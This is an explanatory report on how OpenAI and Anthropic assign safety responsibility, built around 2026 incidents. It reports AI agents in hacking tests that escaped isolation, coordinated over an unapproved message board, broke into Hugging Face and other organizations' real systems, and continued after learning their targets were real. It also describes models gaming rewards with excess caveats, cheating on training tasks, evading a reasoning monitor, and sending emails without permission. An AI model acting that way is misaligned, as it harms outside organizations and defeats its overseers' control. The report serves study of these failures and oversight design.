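OpenAI reorganized its safety teams that same month. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which relays a *Wired* report of July 10, says that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff he was leaving. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, previously vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head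 of safety systems under her.

The table sets these changes beside the events that OpenAI later described in its technical report on the incident.

| 2026 | Organization | Agents under test |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | – | An internal team notices an agent using an unapproved message board, and some agents reaching the internet |
| June 27 | – | First security alert; on-call staff advise that the test can continue |
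| July 5–7 | – | Second alert; OpenAI makes repairs and resumes testing |
| Week of July 6 | Safety teams move under Glaese; news of Heidecke's departure | Agents reach the internet again on July 8 |
| July 11–13 | – | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 19–21 | – | Third alert; OpenAI stops the tests, links its agents to the attack and discloses it |
| End of July | Preparedness disbanded, according to the *Financial Times*; OpenAI denies it | Research model shut down |

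The merger cannot explain why OpenAI missed warnings in May and June, because Heidecke still ran safety systems then and Preparedness still had its own head. It was also not a response to the attack, because OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents ten days after *Wired* reported the merger. The merger may have made the response harder. According to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, *Wired* described a "messy reorganization" of the teams that oversee alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models, just as the company was discovering what its agents had done. But there is no public evidence that the reorganization delayed anything.

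### The dispute over Preparedness

In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. Senior staff in separate teams had taken over areas such as biological and cyber risk, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*.

An OpenAI spokesperson told the Indian outlet ETV Bharat, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). OpenAI said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. It gave The Next Web the same statement. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web added the denial on August 18.

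The two sides agree that different people lead the work on each kind of risk, but disagree about whether those people still form a team. OpenAI did not mention a head of Preparedness in its statement. Dylan Scandinaro, who joined from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, had moved to studying the implications of AI that improves itself. Jain could do his old job of comparing risks across fields, but she also has the rest of safety systems to look after. The Hugging Face attack illustrates why someone should make that comparison. It began in a cybersecurity test, but the agents' willingness to attack another company was an alignment problem.

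The change was also less sudden than the headlines suggested. Aleksander Mądry, an early head of Preparedness, moved to research on reasoning in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had stepped down by April 2025 and become an intern on a healthcare team. OpenAI said then that several teams already shared the preparedness work and that the Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee, had taken over governance. Sandhini Agarwal chaired that committee in 2025. Axios reported that she left the company in July 2026. The chair rotates every year, so she may have handed it over by then.

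A former employee said in April 2025 that safety procedures were so siloed that the employee could never tell what OpenAI had promised, whether it had kept the promise, or who was working on it. This is one anonymous person's account from more than a year before the merger. If it is accurate, OpenAI had trouble tracking who was responsible for what while Preparedness still existed.

### The warnings before the attack

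Nearly everything outsiders know about who was told what comes from OpenAI. The best independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked at OpenAI for six days with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack.

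METR did not examine how OpenAI investigated the incident or what it planned to change, and it did not see OpenAI's report before publication. It looked mainly at July 7 to 13, so it cannot confirm who inside the company knew about the agents in May or June. OpenAI could remove non-public information, though METR says this took out nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

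By OpenAI's own account, people at the company had several chances to act before the attack. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. OpenAI does not name the team or say whom it told.

On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about the research environment. Responders traced the activity to one of the hacking tests and found that its agents were using a message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call response staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

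The second alert, on July 5, followed an outage. Responders found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal system. They took the system offline, revoked the agents' credentials, made repairs, and told the software's developer about the flaw. Testing resumed on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered.

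Responders had found the message board only eight days before the second alert, so the leaders' ignorance seems to come partly from information getting lost within incident response, not only from a gap between research and security. One possible reason is that the June responders treated the agents' behavior as part of a hacking test, in which hacking is normal. OpenAI does not explain the responders' advice.

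Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its own data. The third alert came on July 19, and responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. On July 20 they found credentials that matched those in Hugging Face's investigation, and OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably involved.

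Shutting down the research model took longer. Staff reported by July 23 that they had stopped all work with its model family. But OpenAI says training and use of the model itself ended on July 25, and that it found and shut down one more version from the family on July 29. This suggests that nobody had a complete list of where these models were running.

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed warning signs and failed to act on them. Stopping the June test might not have prevented the attack, since the agents involved in July came from later tests. But it would have given staff a reason to ask what the agents were saying to each other before starting more tests.

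### A failure with three sets of contributors

Security staff had to contain the agents, but people who designed the tests and trained the models also contributed to the failure.

The testers had a good reason to turn safeguards off, because they can learn little about how well a model hacks if it refuses to. But this meant the security of the test environment had to prevent whatever the safeguards would have. The testers also gave the agents some tasks that might have been impossible, as the test's creators had already warned. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Someone could have removed the doubtful tasks or limited how long agents worked on them.

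OpenAI later found that the research model had increasingly learned to probe systems outside its task. Training rewarded this probing when it helped the model finish. The company had been monitoring its models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work, but mostly when its own staff used them for coding. It monitored training runs and tests less closely.

Each group could reasonably have relied on another. Testers could expect the environment to contain the model, and security staff had set its controls for the threats they knew about. Alignment researchers had little reason to prioritize a prototype over models that millions of people would use. OpenAI's products were better protected. In the company's own preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software from its coding product cut the model's tendency to attack systems outside its task to less than 1% of the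 original level. The results suggest that OpenAI had useful protections and did not use them in its laboratory.

### Who has each duty now

OpenAI promised clearer "ownership for safety, security, and alignment concerns" in its technical report. The table compares the arrangements during the incident with those OpenAI announced in August. The report does not name the team that ran the tests, so the link to Preparedness in the first row is inferred from that team's earlier duties.

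| Duty | During the incident | Announced in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Running the tests | Probably Preparedness, at least in part | Alignment tests for internal models as well as public ones |
| Securing the environment | Team not named; network rules varied by task | Stricter isolation for all research, with further barriers for high-risk work |
| Watching the agents | A security tool; limited monitoring of reasoning | Monitoring of reasoning across training and tests of the most advanced models |
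| Answering alerts | On-call response staff | Security and research staff, who can end an experiment |
| Deciding when to pause, whom to notify and when to restart | No decision-maker named | A protocol that will specify who decides |
| Reviewing the changes | – | Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee |

When the new monitoring raises a serious alert, OpenAI pages staff at any hour. The clearest improvement is that OpenAI now expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. In June, the test went on unless someone saw a need to stop it. The new rule could have stopped the July 19 tests about five hours sooner.

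It is less certain that the rule would have helped on June 27. That alert came from a security tool, but OpenAI describes the 30-minute rule in connection with its monitoring of reasoning. The responders also knew the activity was real, so they might have dismissed it as harmless without calling it a false alarm. OpenAI does not say what happens if the three teams disagree.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But the company used what it learned from this incident to improve its monitors. If the current system includes those improvements, OpenAI has partly tested it on a case it already knew.

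Someone also needs to be responsible for notifying victims. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. Australian officials said that an OpenAI agent had also gained unauthorized access to a government health-statistics portal in June, but Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained in September that the company had taken "way too long" to tell his government. Under the August plan, the new protocol was to settle who handles such notifications, but the plan did not name anyone.

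Two bodies review the changes. The Safety Advisory Group only advises, while the Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, oversees the company's practices from outside management. Neither is likely to be available immediately when an agent misbehaves in the middle of the night, so stopping it quickly depends on the people on call and on whether their managers support them afterwards.

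### The arguments for and against the merger

In his July memo, Chen gave coordination as the reason for the merger. He wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, so "we have bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He told *Wired* that safety staff should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches. According to The Next Web, critics think a safety team that reports to research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product.

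Events during training support Chen. The research model picked up bad habits then, and safety researchers who worked closely with the people running the training might have spotted them before anyone gave the model a hacking test. OpenAI now monitors reasoning during training and plans to set thresholds at which staff must intervene. Both should be easier when safety and research staff work in one organization.

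The merger does less to address the missed alerts. Chen moved the safety teams, but the people who let the test continue in June were on-call responders, and the leaders who did not know about the message board in July were in charge of incident response. Both groups might still have lacked the information they needed even if safety staff and model trainers had been in better contact. Chen's appeal to speed resembles Microsoft's reasons for moving its ethics staff in 2022.

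The incident gives little support to the critics' argument either. Nobody has reported that a safety researcher asked to stop a test and a research manager refused. The critics are predicting what will happen the next time stopping would seriously delay research. Suppose an alert interrupts a training run that has already taken months of work, and the safety researcher thinks it is serious while the research lead thinks it is a false alarm. Both now answer to Glaese. Her background in alignment may make her more likely to side with caution, but she is also responsible for the research that the pause would delay. With separate reporting lines, the disagreement would have to go to someone above them both, which would take longer but make it harder to settle the matter quietly.

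### OpenAI's pauses after July

OpenAI held back several models after the merger, so its leaders could still say no. It delayed training runs for its most advanced models after the attack. The Next Web reported that OpenAI slowed work on its next model in early August because the model's hacking ability had reached what OpenAI calls a critical threshold. Axios reported on August 18 that OpenAI had paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release.

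These decisions count against the strongest version of the critics' case. Even if OpenAI broke up Preparedness in July, it could still act on a dangerous test result a few days later. But OpenAI has not said who made the August decision, and Altman or Brockman may have made it personally while regulators and reporters were watching. That would show that top executives were willing to stop, but not that a safety researcher could have made them stop when there was less outside scrutiny.

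Stronger evidence came in September, when OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October, according to a Reuters summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits set for it. Unlike with the flattering GPT-4o update, doubts about behavior stopped the release before any customer used the model. OpenAI had just been through a public scandal over agents exceeding their limits, so it was most likely to take this fault seriously. It may still be less willing to hold back a model for flattering people.

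### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency, resigned in the autumn after more than three years at the company. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he argued that OpenAI fixes safety problems only once they appear, which makes failures certain. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that he cited the Hugging Face attack and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear engineering and aviation, where a single failed part or human error should not cause a disaster.

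The first week of July fits his description. OpenAI found a serious fault, repaired it and restarted the tests within two days, and then the agents found another way out. In its technical report, the company has since reached a similar conclusion about safeguards, calling for several independent layers of protection. Robinson goes further. He thinks the company's habit of releasing systems and learning from the results is itself unsafe. He said he should have stayed to fight for a change in thinking, but found this next to impossible at the pace OpenAI works.

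### Three researchers lose their jobs

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had played key roles in investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*. On October 8 they published a letter to board members and OpenAI's safety committees, and the company replied the next day.

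Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. He says the company told him in person that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organizations. He took this to suggest that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. The letter says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

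Wang's case was about an executive's email. According to Financial Express, she says OpenAI gave her access to the inbox for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it. She says that IT did not act, and that she later opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately.

OpenAI said all three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what they described in their letter. It denied firing them for raising safety concerns and said it had never fired anyone for that. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company also sent staff a memo about the dispute.

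The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI has given no specific example of a breach, so its claim can't be checked, though employers often keep such details private. The researchers have an interest in presenting their dismissals as retaliation. Their own accounts suggest they were dismissed for more than one reason, since Wang's mistake with an inbox has little to do with Korbak's conversations with METR. Both sides could be partly right, because a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who have become inconvenient.

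Korbak believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Before the letter, *The Information* had reported that OpenAI's latest models had designs that made their reasoning harder to monitor, and the three researchers denied leaking the story. OpenAI's plan after the attack relies heavily on reading that reasoning. If a new design makes models more capable but harder to monitor, someone has to decide whether the loss is acceptable. Research staff would normally choose the design, and since July the safety staff who might object have reported to the same vice president.

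OpenAI agreed with the researchers that keeping models monitorable requires a commitment from the whole industry, including itself. It pointed to its published research on the subject but did not say who could reject a design for being too hard to monitor.

In the letter, the researchers also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety assessors work inside the company, and not to use the firings as a "pretext for stepping away from those partnerships", as Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports. OpenAI replied that it was finalizing contracts with assessors and would announce details within weeks. The contracts will not help much if employees are afraid to answer the assessors' questions. According to the researchers, OpenAI was still writing its internal policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak thought he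 was following them. His successor will need to know what they may tell METR, but OpenAI has not said publicly what Korbak shouldn't have told it.

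## Anthropic's division between alignment and safeguards

At Anthropic, the alignment team develops Claude's persona, and Safeguards enforces the usage policy. At OpenAI, a separate Model Behavior team did the persona work until 2025. OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive in July 2026 to bring safety staff closer to decisions about models. Some of Anthropic's safety staff were already training the model by then.

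Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap separates safeguards from alignment. Safeguards work aims to prevent dangerous use of the models by customers and inside the company. Alignment work aims to ensure that the models don't cause harm on their own and that they follow Claude's constitution. Security is a separate field. The company expects many of its goals to require people to coordinate "across reporting lines".

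### Character as alignment work

By June 2024, Anthropic was publishing its character work under the heading of alignment. *Claude's Character* (2024) pointed out that developers generally train models to avoid harm, whereas people we admire also try to tell the truth without being unkind. By that standard, a model that praises a hopeless business plan has a fault even if nobody is harmed. At OpenAI in 2025, some testers called much the same fault a change in tone.

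Amanda Askell, a philosopher who leads the character work, is the constitution's main author. Carlsmith (2025) announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character and the constitution. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, where he wrote about AI systems that might seek power or scheme. The people who decide how Claude should talk to users therefore include someone who has worked on much more severe dangers.

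This arrangement should catch sycophancy early, because the team that decides what good conduct is can also train and test for it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an episode from February 2026 that suggests how this can work. Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, learned to earn a reward meant for honesty by overusing disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a point before the model had learned to do this. Like GPT-4o when it flattered users, the model had learned to please whatever scored it, but Anthropic caught the fault before release.

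The drawback is that the team partly checks its own work. If its idea of good character has a blind spot, the training data and the tests may both share it. Meta's labelers and reviewers had a similar problem when they worked from the same faulty standards.

### What may fall between the teams

Safeguards staff see far more of what happens after release. Anthropic says Safeguards staff also test the models in depth with outside experts on various policy topics. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) came from Threat Intelligence, a group within Safeguards that investigates real misuse and helps improve the company's defenses. But if the model itself needs to change, Safeguards still has to persuade the fine-tuning teams to change it.

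Suppose a lonely user talks to Claude every night for months and gradually comes to rely on its sympathy instead of on friends. The user isn't doing anything dangerous, so Safeguards has no violation to act on. An alignment researcher who tests each reply separately may find them all kind and honest. The Societal Impacts team, which studies how people use AI and works closely with Safeguards, might notice the pattern, but it would have to bring the finding to the people who train Claude.

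Some faults involve both alignment and safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers. According to NDTV, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 showed "elevated susceptibility" to harmful misuse in new tests where they operated a computer through its screen. Opus 4.6 had also sent emails without permission. Under the roadmap, the misuse is mainly a problem for safeguards and the emails are one for alignment. But both depend on what the model will do once it can click and type, and a lasting fix for either would probably involve training.

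It is also unclear who could delay a model's release because of a flaw in its character. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer for catastrophic risks, who under the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy approved training and release decisions based on assessments of a model's capabilities and safeguards. Those assessments concerned dangers such as help with weapons, so a model that flattered users could have passed them.

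Even for catastrophic risks, Anthropic mostly judges for itself whether a model has reached a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR, which had extensive access to internal data, thought those models might plausibly have crossed an early-warning threshold.

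### What Anthropic measured before the incidents

Before its models got into trouble in the summer of 2026, Anthropic had been measuring how readily they would do damage while finishing a task. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an outside digest of the April system card for Mythos Preview, reports the results of a test in Claude Code, the company's coding product. Evaluators wrote the start of the model's output and checked whether the model went on to do something destructive. Mythos Preview did so in 18–25% of cases, compared with 40–48% for Opus 4.6.

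The digest also reports that Anthropic's monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs, a low rate that would still allow almost 100 cases per million.

These figures come from Anthropic, which trained the model, and they cover only the situations it thought to test. The next model in the line, Mythos 5, did much worse in a situation Anthropic hadn't tested. Outside checks on Anthropic's alignment claims were limited at the time. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's own August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions.

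### Claude models on real systems

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began searching the records of its hacking tests. Within a day it had found three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the incidents involved six of 141,006 test runs. Neither of the two organizations Anthropic had managed to reach by then had noticed the intrusions.

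In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, while assembling records for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

Anthropic at first called the three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and the company thought they had believed this. By August 31, it was describing the incidents as a failure of operational security plus two alignment issues. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

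The new diagnosis also changed who had work to do, because only the people who train the model can fix its judgment, while security staff and an outside partner can fix an open network connection.

Anthropic calls the two alignment issues biased reasoning (which it called "motivated reasoning" in August) and recklessness. For example, a manager tells a demolition crew that a house is empty. The workers find warm food on the table, decide that the owners must have left in a hurry, and keep working. Their reasoning is biased because they interpret the evidence in whatever way lets them continue. They are also reckless if they would keep working even when they thought somebody might be inside.

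To test whether the model acted only because it mistakenly believed the systems were not real, researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that they were. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous, so a mistaken belief cannot be the whole explanation. Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed, almost without question, that the company was part of the exercise.

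An internal research model stopped after it realized that its target was real. Anthropic found this encouraging in July because the model was the newest of the three. But when researchers reran the model from earlier points in the run, it usually continued, so Anthropic now thinks it may have stopped by luck.

A separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is stronger evidence of misalignment, because AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and nothing was misconfigured. The model tried and failed to attack a real software project. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in that run, compared with 0–13% for three other models. AISI found that the model often continued even after being told that its target was a real person with no connection to the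 test.

### Who got each repair

Anthropic's posts describe many repairs but usually say only that "we" made them. The table shows whom the posts identify for each repair. Most rows are based on the August 31 post, and the information on the new alignment tests comes from the September assessment.

| Problem | Repair | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Weak containment of tests | A classifier that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person; stronger isolation | No team named |
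| Partners' test environments | Rules on isolation, scope and monitoring | Each partner, at Anthropic's request |
| Training tasks that reward cheating | A rebuilt review process; every fixed task certified again before use | Environment quality and monitoring teams, and the staff who own each task |
| Biased reasoning and recklessness | New tests before release; more alignment training | Presumably the alignment team, since the assessment appears under its heading |
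| General security of Anthropic's systems | Less access to model weights; outbound traffic blocked by default | Security team |

Training tasks are the best-documented case of divided responsibility. A model can win some reinforcement learning tasks by cheating, and others have no honest solution. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than its reviewers could check them. In April it froze all changes to the tasks for about a month, flagged more than 10% of those in use, and reinstated the flagged tasks only after someone had fixed them. This let reviewers block training data much as a launch review can block a product.

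In some cases, however, human reviewers dismissed an automated warning as a false alarm, and the faulty task stayed in training longer than it should have. Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing warnings. Its alignment and reinforcement learning teams are also working together on better tasks.

It isn't certain that bad training tasks caused the incidents. In an experiment, a model that researchers deliberately trained on 80 tasks it could cheat on attacked simulated outside systems much more readily than Anthropic's released models did. This shows that such tasks can produce the behavior. But the September assessment found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and such reasoning did not become more common during reinforcement learning.

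Newer models did better but were still not reliable. In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about both figures because the newer models took such actions only after saying, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

Anthropic found that Safeguards' classifiers on its public model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three main incidents. The testers had switched such protections off, as OpenAI's testers had, so only the model's own judgment and the test environment could keep Claude out of other companies' systems. In Anthropic's tests, monitoring that reads a model's reasoning after the fact also missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated.

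### An environment that belonged to a partner

One outside partner, which Anthropic named in July as Irregular, supplied the tests in all four incidents. Anthropic wrote in the instructions that there was no internet access, but the partner's environment had it. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says neither company knew about the misconfiguration until Anthropic's review in July.

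Irregular and Anthropic each controlled something the other relied on. Irregular could close the connection, while Anthropic could change the instructions, monitor the model or retrain it. Either could have checked the connection before the tests began or read the logs more carefully afterwards. In one test, Irregular had given its fictional target the same name as a real company's website, which made the mistake easier to make.

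When Shane Jones complained about Copilot Designer, Microsoft and OpenAI each pointed to the other's role. Anthropic instead said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a sensible rule because repairs can proceed before anyone decides who was to blame, but outsiders don't learn whose job it had been to check the connection.

Anthropic has since asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking to follow a set of rules. Tests should have no internet access by default, and testers should verify this before each test. They should also confirm that the task can be solved, tell the model what is in scope, and end any run that goes out of scope. Anthropic resumed outside testing on these terms and says it follows them itself.

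METR agreed to investigate the incidents for an initial eight weeks. Anthropic said it would let employees share confidential information with the investigators, a kind of permission that came into dispute at OpenAI a few weeks later.

### Criticism from staff and from outside

Mrinank Sharma, who led safety research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and publicly warned that the world was "in peril". He also suggested that companies often struggle to act on their values.

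A better-known departure came from outside the safety staff. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, resigned in September and accused AI laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, replied that Coxon was right that AI developers believe the technology could kill everyone. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also said the company had no plan yet. Anthropic is fairly open to bad news if its alignment lead can say this publicly, but that doesn't show he could stop a model.

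The blogger Zvi thinks Anthropic's technical staff take safety more seriously than people at other laboratories, but that much of the company doesn't share their attitude. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he describes encountering a belief at the company that Anthropic will muddle through because it is better at operations than its rivals. The July diagnosis of an operational failure fits this criticism, though Anthropic's researchers corrected it within six weeks.

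*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published in November, describes worries among staff at both companies, based on more than two dozen sources. Some thought the problems could still be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe, and that it may hold back releases even at a commercial cost. One of the models in Anthropic's July incidents was an internal research model, so a check before public release would not have covered it.

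Anthropic's speed makes all of this harder. METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who says he leads much of the safety work, replied that he had reached many of the same conclusions. He accepted that the company's heavy redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speedup could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

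### Staff moves and a delayed model

Anthropic had begun moving people to security work before any of these incidents came to light. In early April its security team started directing a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers moved to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

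During those months, the security team had nearly full control of its field. It had noticed a problem, and its priorities could override other teams' work until the problem was fixed. But Anthropic concedes that the effort overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The people running it were thinking about model theft and about agents inside the company's own systems, but the July incidents happened in a partner's test environment.

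On November 30, chief executive Dario Amodei announced a larger change in an essay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Moving people out of model training should slow the work that creates new risks and speed up the work that reduces them.

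Amodei also postponed pretraining of the next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said no particular incident had prompted it. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

The announcement came 11 days after Anthropic's stock-market debut, when the company had new shareholders to satisfy. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors did not punish it for the delay. The decision shows that the chief executive can delay training without a new scandal at his own company. The February rollback and the April freeze are better evidence about the staff below him, who stopped training or changes to it over specific faults, months before outsiders knew of them.

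Amodei said the delay would last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, does not say whether the heads of alignment and Safeguards would each have to agree before training begins.

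## Rules on who must own a risk and who must check

Amodei delayed Anthropic's next model on his own initiative, whereas the European Union has tried to settle in advance who inside an AI developer should manage a risk and who should check on them. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Companies that don't sign the code still have to obey the Act.

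The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The rules on responsibility are in the safety and security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. This chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk from the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The experts who led the Code's drafting assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have such models.

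### Four roles inside the company

Companies that sign the chapter commit to defining responsibilities for systemic risk at every level. The table lists the four roles and the people the Code suggests for each.

| Role | Task | Who could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee or an independent council |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and managers under them |
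| Support and monitoring | Help the owners, check on them and assess risks | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
| Assurance | Tell the board whether the arrangements are adequate | A head of internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate |

Under the Code, the people whose work creates a risk own it. A head of research can already get a model changed and usually delay it, so the Code mainly adds a duty to manage the risk. A separate executive must watch the head of research.

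Mia Glaese, who runs both research and safety at OpenAI, could not be that separate executive, and neither could Jimmy Ba when he led both at xAI. But OpenAI could comply by giving the monitoring role to someone else. A company that fills the roles as the Code describes is presumed to comply. The Code also allows other arrangements, but a company that uses one would have to show that it complies.

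The rules on responsibility do not specify who can refuse a release. Before a company puts a model on the market, it must decide whether the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. But the rules do not establish whose judgment prevails if the head of research thinks the risks are acceptable and the monitoring executive disagrees. Companies must describe their division of responsibility in a safety framework and notify the EU's AI Office of it. The public may see only a summary, so regulators could know who decides at a particular company when outsiders don't.

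The Code also requires the board to monitor whether people with these responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Such a rule might have helped OpenAI's Superalignment team when executives refused its requests for chips. However, the Code only requires resources to be "appropriate" to the risk, which is even less specific than OpenAI's promise of 20%.

Its terms on risk culture are even looser. Signs of a healthy culture include leaders who explain the framework to staff, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and company action on internal reports. By that last measure, Microsoft would have had trouble defending an inbox that gave Shane Jones no way to follow his complaints.

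The Code also mentions not retaliating against people who inform the "competent authorities" about systemic risks. That would not clearly protect the OpenAI researchers who say they lost their jobs over contact with outside safety organizations, since METR, one such organization, is a nonprofit, not a public authority.

### Flattery, emotional reliance and bad standards

Under the Code, every signatory must consider four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, using a list of examples that includes public mental health, discrimination, child sexual abuse material, and intimate images made without consent.

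A further risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. The table applies these terms to earlier failures. The judgments in the last column are inferences, not rulings by the Commission.

| Failure | Closest match in the Code | Would it count? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Harmful manipulation | Probably not |
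| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | Public mental health | Doubtful |
| Meta's standards on romance with children | Fundamental rights | Probably not |
| Grok's sexualized images | Abuse material and intimate images | Doubtful |
| Agents that broke into other companies | Loss of control and cyberattacks | Yes, if the rules reach models under test |

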